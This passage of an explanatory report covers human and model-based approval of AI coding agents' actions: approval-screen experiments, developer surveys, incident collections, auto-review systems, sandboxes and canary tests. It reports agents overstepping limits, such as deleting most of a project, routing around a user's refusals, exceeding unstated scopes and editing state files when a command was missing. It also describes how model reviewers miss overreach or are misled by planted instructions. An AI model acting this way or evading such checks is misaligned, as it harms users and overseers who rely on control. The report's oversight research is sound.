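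That drawback matters more when bad requests are rare. Suppose the shop's supervisor performed like these volunteers on 400 requests, 9 of them improper. With the first screen, the supervisor would approve about 5 improper refunds and block 33 proper ones. With the last screen, the supervisor would approve about 2 improper refunds and block 55 proper ones, and reading time would roughly double, from 1.8 hours a day to 3.7. But the supervisor would see far fewer bad requests than the volunteers did, and so would probably refuse fewer requests and miss more improper ones with either screen.

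Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two screens contain the same facts, and the 8-point difference between them could be due to chance. The adjusted estimate ranged from 20 points fewer malicious approvals to 4 points more. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, both screens led to 7 wrong approvals out of 30, so a single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of events.

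The consequence statements in this experiment were always correct, but in real use, software has to work them out from the agent's recorded steps. In a separate test, the researchers' software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer who has learned to trust its statements might approve many of the violations it misses, but nobody has tested how people respond to a wrong statement.

### Confident and wrong

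People can miss a problem even when they have time to check and make an effort to do so. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote code with a silent defect, meaning a mistake that the supplied checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

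One task was to calculate a club member's balance, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero, would have exposed the mistake, but rerunning the supplied example would not have.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They went beyond the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but this produced evidence of the defect in only 35. In 5 of those 35, the participant saw the evidence on the screen but didn't recognize what it meant. An observer who saw only that people were running tests and asking questions would have greatly overestimated how well they were reviewing the code.

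The participants overestimated it too. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they had and 5.8 minutes on the others.

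After three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions had failed. Participants then fixed 51.4% of silent defects, up from 27.8%. Practice may explain some of the gain, since the study had no comparison group without feedback. In the visual search experiments, feedback made people more reluctant to report rare targets. In this study, however, one task in three contained a silent defect, so participants mostly learned from the feedback that they had missed something.

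A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the effect needs a larger test.

These participants reviewed finished code, which they could run and test. Someone deciding whether an agent may delete a folder usually can't try the deletion first. The experiment is therefore better evidence about misplaced confidence than about how many bad actions people would approve.

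### How developers review their own agents

The experiments used other people's tasks, but the evidence on developers' own work is mostly self-reported. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). When asked about changes over time, 33.6% said they had become less careful.

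Among respondents, 76.6% said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did when a request was unexpected. If these accounts are accurate, many of the requests that people approve with little checking are low-risk, and an overall approval rate would make their review look worse than it is. But the accounts may not be fully accurate, since 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions while only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully.

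In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found less evidence that people are more careful with risky actions. They asked about seven types of action, such as reading secrets, running destructive commands and using the internet. Of the developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files, but it was still 21%.

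Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not reliably more careful when approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing the code afterwards can't replace checking actions before approving them, because an agent that reads a password file or deletes a database may leave no trace in the code. Developers who examined the exact changes to files were more careful about four of the seven types of action, perhaps because they had something concrete to look at.

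Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Among those who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, since those who approve freely may, for example, see more incidents in their own work. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action.

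Both surveys recruited volunteers, and people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions, and of the 380 they discarded, 251 had been completed too quickly.

Approvals that people give when tired or rushed can mislead software that learns from them. Salerno and colleagues warn that if a developer clicks "allow" 30 times to meet a deadline, a system that learns from past decisions may infer that the developer wants such actions allowed in future.

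Even a rejection may not achieve what the reviewer intended. One of their interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. Similarly, if the shop's supervisor rejects a $300 refund and the agent then offers $300 in store credit, the shop still takes a loss.

### When nobody reviewed the action

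Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, in which agents had misused files or could have done so. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

User review of actions was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had switched prompts off or set the software to approve everything, so nobody judged the action. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to make a good decision. Six reports were in both groups.

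One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its protection against deletion so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The mistake was removing the prompt for one job and leaving it off for the next, rather than a lapse of attention. Broad allow-rules similarly let later actions run without a prompt.

The 105 reports can't show how often reviewers fail, because the collection doesn't include the total number of actions that people reviewed. People also tend to publish a report when something goes wrong, and seldom when an approval prompt leads them to reject an action. Most reports had more than one cause. The model's mistakes contributed to 168, and limitations of the surrounding software contributed to 218.

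### What the studies agree on, and what nobody has measured

In every experiment with planted actions, people approved a substantial share of the bad ones, from 24% with Hossain and colleagues' best screen to 86% in Anthropic's trial. This range is too wide for a single figure to describe how reliable human approval is. In the surveys, many developers say that they skim prompts or approve them by default, which supports the general finding.

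The more specific findings each rest on one study of agents. Anthropic measured a decline within a session, although experiments with phone warnings found a similar decline over three weeks. Yan tested whether writing rules makes people approve more. The comparison of approval screens comes from an experiment with 20 people per screen.

No study has followed experts for months as they review agents' actions on their own production systems. These experts should be better than hired testers at catching bad actions, because they know the systems well and have a strong reason to protect them. But they also see very few bad actions and have plenty of time to get used to the prompts, which should make them more likely to miss one. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, or studied a full-time reviewer like the shop's supervisor, who works through agents' requests all day and answers for the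 mistakes.

The shop could estimate what share of improper refunds its supervisor catches by adding made-up ones to the queue and making sure that none is paid. An estimate accurate to within 10 percentage points would need up to 96 made-up refunds, or about ten weeks at two per working day. Rechecking approved refunds would be slower. If the supervisor misses 5 improper refunds a day, a second person who rechecks 40 approved refunds a day would find about one improper refund every two days.

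## What can reduce the number of approvals, and at what price?

The most direct way to reduce the number of approvals people handle is to have a language model answer most of the prompts. Claude Code does this in auto mode, now its default for interactive sessions. People get far fewer prompts, but the model makes its own mistakes. Other remedies leave the decisions to people and try to reduce how many they have to make.

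### How auto mode decides

Fixed rules determine which actions go to the model-based reviewer. According to Anthropic, tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without review, and so do actions that match a user's own narrow allow rules. Edits to files inside the project also skip review, because version control keeps the old versions and a programmer can inspect the changes later. Shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere go to the reviewer.

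The reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reads the same material again, reasons about it and makes the final decision. The stages differ only in their last instruction, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first.

| Test set | Kind of error | After the fast filter | After both stages |
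| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed about 810 of 850 false blocks, but it also let through about 5 more of the 52 cases of overreach. This is worthwhile if overreach is rare. For example, if 1 in 1,000 calls were overreach, the reasoning stage would prevent about 810 false blocks in 10,000 calls and let through about one more case of overreach.

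The 17% is about 9 of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

An agent can try another way after a block, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns the decision to the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

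### Danger is easier to recognize than consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer misjudged consent rather than danger. It can judge danger mostly from the command itself, since deleting a database is dangerous whoever asked for it. To judge consent, it has to interpret the user's description of a task, and users rarely specify how far their permission goes. An earlier approval of a similar action in the session can also mislead the reviewer, because that approval may not cover the new action, just as a supervisor's approval of one $300 refund doesn't cover the customer's next refund.

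This may also explain why misses rose as false blocks fell. The second stage clears a flagged action when it finds a good reason to, and a loosely related remark from the user can look like such a reason. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The reviewer doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It doesn't receive tool results either, because they may contain planted instructions. As a result, if an agent cancels job "abc123", the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. When one agent delegates work to another, the second treats the first's instructions as if they came from the user. Auto mode therefore reviews the instructions at the handover, when it can still compare them with the user's request.

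### Flagged sessions and synthetic attacks

In August 2026, Anthropic published results from real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, rating how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval.

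These are shares of flagged sessions, and the announcement doesn't report how many sessions were flagged in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate.

Users also chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who goes back to checking every call when working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm. Session length may bias the comparison the other way, since auto-mode sessions tend to run longer and give the agent more chances to do damage.

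In its own analysis, Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but the figure could be the same even if every block were a mistake. At a false-block rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 26 reviewed calls has a 10% chance of at least one false block, if errors are independent.

The results on attacks come from a cleaner experiment. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and kept others secret. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. On the secret attacks, the reviewer then caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, its miss rate fell from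 12% to 7%. The improvement on the secret attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than patch known examples, but the 7% can't be used as a miss rate for ordinary work.

### When the user hasn't stated the limits

Auto mode does much worse when a request doesn't fully specify which items the agent may touch. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, built AmPermBench from 128 such requests, all with clear goals, such as cancelling jobs or cleaning up old files. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far.

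Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the reviewer because they were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. Agents often edited the file that recorded the system's state when the command they expected was unavailable. The reviewer judged the other 160 actions. It missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's 17% to the different tasks.

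Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on newer versions of three products. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that was in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. For example, one user asked an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but this limit wasn't in the request.

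The researchers then added one sentence to each request that stated the limits, and submitted the same actions again.

| Product | Misses, limits unstated | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, limits unstated | False blocks, limits stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The Claude Code figures for misses are based on only 24 actions, which the reviewer judged inconsistently. It missed 13, 10 and 16 of them in three rounds with the original requests.

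A stronger model did not solve the problem. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more when they used one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which the product treats as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 harmless actions rose from 23 to 134.

Approval prompts let users apply limits they haven't stated, such as whose files the agent may delete, and the error rates don't measure this advantage. A model-based reviewer can apply those limits only if the user writes them down, which also helps the agent. When Yang and colleagues ran all the tasks again with the limits stated, the agents proposed no forbidden action in 384 runs, and Claude Code reached the correct final result in 94% of its tasks, up from 25%. However, the added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct.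 Real users would forget some limits and get others wrong.

Suppose a model-based reviewer screens the shop's 400 daily requests, 9 of them improper, and passes only the ones it finds suspicious to the supervisor. The error rates in the table come from coding, so the table illustrates the range and doesn't predict the shop's results.

| Claude Code's error rates, as measured by | Requests passed to the supervisor | Improper ones among them | Improper ones that skip the supervisor |
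| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Yang and colleagues, limits unstated | 167 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | 16 | 8.3 | 0.7 |

With clear limits, the supervisor would read 16 requests a day instead of 400. About half of those 16 would be improper, so the rarity of improper requests would no longer be a problem. With unclear limits, the supervisor would still read 167 a day, and most improper refunds would be paid without the supervisor seeing them.

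### What a sandbox contributes

OpenAI's coding agent Codex works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in its working folder and run local commands without approval. It has to ask before doing anything outside the sandbox. A model-based reviewer called Auto-review can answer these requests instead of a person. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, turning this feature on doesn't change the sandbox's limits.

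*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way, and after three it stopped to ask the user. The sandbox therefore avoided far more approvals than auto-review did, while auto-review reduced the remaining interruptions from 720 to 3.

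On synthetic tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overreach. It also refused 99.3% of attacks that used planted instructions to run hostile code or send data out, but this fell to 90.2% when the test included deletions and tampering with data. OpenAI's researchers often agreed that the missed deletions were too minor to block. Trębacz and colleagues also report that people and automated tools found ways to mislead Auto-review, and that it never examines what an agent does inside the sandbox.

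The miss rate is about 10% on OpenAI's tests and 92% in the table above, a gap that the unstated limits seem unlikely to fully explain. Codex's design explains part of it. Codex rates both how well the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. Yang and colleagues found that, when the limits were stated, Codex gave 76 of 84 forbidden actions a low authorization rating. It blocked all 46 of those it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk. OpenAI's synthetic cases involve leaks, weakened security and irreversible operations, which such a design is more likely to stop than the deletion of a colleague's old files.

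In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks using planted instructions succeeded against one OpenAI model 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate without auto mode was only 0.09%, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time the figures appeared.

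A sandbox needs upkeep. Anthropic notes that somebody has to configure it for each new capability, and that any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy for the company's own staff that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A list of allowed destinations goes out of date, just as a bank's list of approved payees does.

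The shop's agent can't work without the payment service, but the shop could pay refunds from a separate account that is topped up to $5,000 each day. That would cap losses at that amount per day without any approvals, though legitimate refunds would also stop if the money ran out on a busy day.

### What stays in code

Code-based rules are still necessary with a model-based reviewer. In Claude Code, deny rules apply before the reviewer reads anything, and Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use them to forbid the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it. Code also has to prevent commands from bypassing the reviewer, so auto mode sets aside exceptions broad enough to let any command skip review. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a project's settings files can't switch a session into auto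 mode or turn approvals off, so downloading somebody else's project doesn't weaken a programmer's controls.

Anthropic has also introduced "hard denies", categories of action that the reviewer should never approve, even if the user asks. One covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. A hard deny still relies on a model to recognize that an action belongs to the category, but the reviewer no longer has to judge whether the user consented, which is where it makes most of its mistakes.

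The shop could divide the work in a similar way. Code would refuse every refund to an account flagged for fraud and send all other refunds above $1,000 to the supervisor. A model would screen the remaining refunds between $200 and $1,000, so a persuasive customer could mislead it only about those.

Some of the limits that Yang and colleagues added could also be written as code, because they specify an owner, an environment and a piece of software. A rule can compare these if it has access to reliable records.

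### Reversible actions and sorting by consequence

An action that the user can easily undo needs less review beforehand. Auto mode lets file edits through without review for this reason, but the results of Ji and colleagues show a weakness in this reasoning. Restoring an old file doesn't undo what other programs did after they read the changed one. A team therefore has to decide whether both the edit and its effects can be undone.

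Delaying some actions can make them reversible. If the shop held each refund for an hour, the supervisor could look over the list and cancel a payment without approving the rest. Customers would wait an hour for their money, and the delay would protect the shop only if someone checked the list.

Another approach is to sort actions by consequence and ask only about serious ones. When Yan had people in a trial set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, the rules reduced prompts but also made people approve more overreach. Yan categorized the actions by hand for that trial and separately tested whether a language model could do it. On 100 unfamiliar tools, the model identified the right main action for 90% but the complete set of labels for only 69%. In a simulation over all 120 labeled tools, a rule of "never" failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and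 stopped 4% of those it shouldn't have. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered the first rate to 11% but raised the second to 7%.

Reducing the number of prompts reduces decision time by a smaller proportion. In Yan's trial, the group that decided all 18 actions spent an average of 142 seconds on its decisions. Another group, for whom a model had already allowed 8 of the actions, spent an average of 120 seconds. This group had 44% fewer prompts but spent only 16% less time, because people spent about 12 seconds on each remaining request instead of 8.

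### Approving a plan or a finished batch

Users reject Claude Code's plans far more often than its single requests. A plan shows where the work is going before the agent has done anything, so it is a natural place to object. But approving a plan protects the user only if the agent then follows it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that experienced developers often treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. The finding comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents.

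Code can check part of this. If the shop has to refund 40 recalled coffee machines at $260 each, the supervisor could approve one list of orders and amounts, and a rule could then refuse any payment that isn't on it. That replaces 40 prompts with one. But a mistake in the list could cost up to $10,400, and a supervisor who only skims it has in effect approved 40 refunds without reading them. The method suits refunds better than programming, where the agent often can't know the necessary steps in advance.

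Review can also wait until the end of a piece of work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent complete a logical unit and then present all its changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related actions side by side. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions under auto mode than it did before. One engineer at Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished proposals in the morning. For unreleased code, the worst outcome of a late review is usually wasted work. But a payment or a message to a customer takes effect before a late review can stop it. An engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

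The evidence for both approaches is less direct than the tests of model-based reviewers. People reject a high share of plans, but the rejection rate doesn't show how many harmful plans they catch.

### Planted test requests

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors, which they call canaries, to check whether a reviewer is still paying attention. If a reviewer misses them, the organization can give the reviewer a break, a different task or more training. Canaries can show whether reducing the number of approvals has helped, but they don't reduce the number themselves.

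The results are noisy because the samples are small. Suppose the shop plants two improper refunds each working day and gives the supervisor a break after any week in which they catch six or fewer of the ten. A supervisor who catches 80% of them would get an unnecessary break in about 12% of weeks, and one whose catch rate had fallen to 50% would get a break in about 83% of weeks. The test is therefore useful over weeks, but it can't detect that the supervisor is tired on a particular afternoon.

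The planted requests also take up the supervisor's time. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge performance. Reviewers may learn to spot the tests. A supervisor who recognizes made-up customers by their odd names would score well and still miss real fraud.

### What products offer

In early summer 2026, Michael and Roesner examined how five commercial agents handle permissions and found that most offered either frequent prompts or a model-based reviewer that users had little control over. Codex had a visible switch for Auto-review, but it applied to all tools at once. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even with its "Needs approval" setting selected. ChatGPT asked about every action covered by its permissions, but its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings.

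None of the 21 reviewed research systems combined low user effort, formally defined rules and enforcement by ordinary code. The products have also changed since that review. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

Michael and Roesner describe two related surveys. Zhang and Wang studied 18 web agents and found that permissions were often too coarse, that options for withdrawing them were missing or deceptive, and that the permission applied could be broader than the one the user chose. Wang and others reviewed how agents keep to a user's intentions and consider interaction between people and agents essential. Michael and Roesner agree that users need control, but want enforcement that relies less on asking them.

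### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of agents itself weakens human oversight. An agent produces plans, tool calls and reports faster than anyone can read them, while its user is trying to get other work done. Because the agent is usually right, the user seldom has to step in, and so loses track of what the agent is doing and gets less practice at the task. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, since the better a system works, the less prepared its operator is for the rare failure.

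They add that training could make this worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, a hurried approval counts as much as a careful one, and the model may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that people approve without much thought.

The evidence in their position paper is uneven. Studies of developers support the claim that people fall behind and take shortcuts. The evidence for lost skills comes largely from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from people's own accounts. The training loop is possible, but nobody has demonstrated it yet. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, research on how people actually oversee AI systems is only beginning.

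One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user must follow as they happen. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because tired people may not read them.

Many of their proposals deliberately slow the reviewer down. For example, the shop's supervisor might have to examine the photograph and record a decision before reading the agent's assessment. Other proposals concern how the organization manages reviewers. Reviewers should take breaks, rotate between tasks, regularly do the underlying work without AI, and not gain from the actions they approve. An employer should also watch for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same.

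Spending an extra 30 seconds on each of 400 requests would take 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. A good model-based reviewer might leave only 16 requests, which would take an extra 8 minutes. Careful review is therefore much more practical once something else has reduced the number of requests. But the supervisor would then get less practice, which is why Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep doing some of the work themselves.

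Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on the system, and override, reverse or disregard its output. The requirement would probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that handles refunds. Overseers don't have to approve every action to meet these duties, so a company could use sandboxes, plan approval or a model-based reviewer and still comply. But a person who clicks "approve" all day without reading would not be providing the oversight the article describes.
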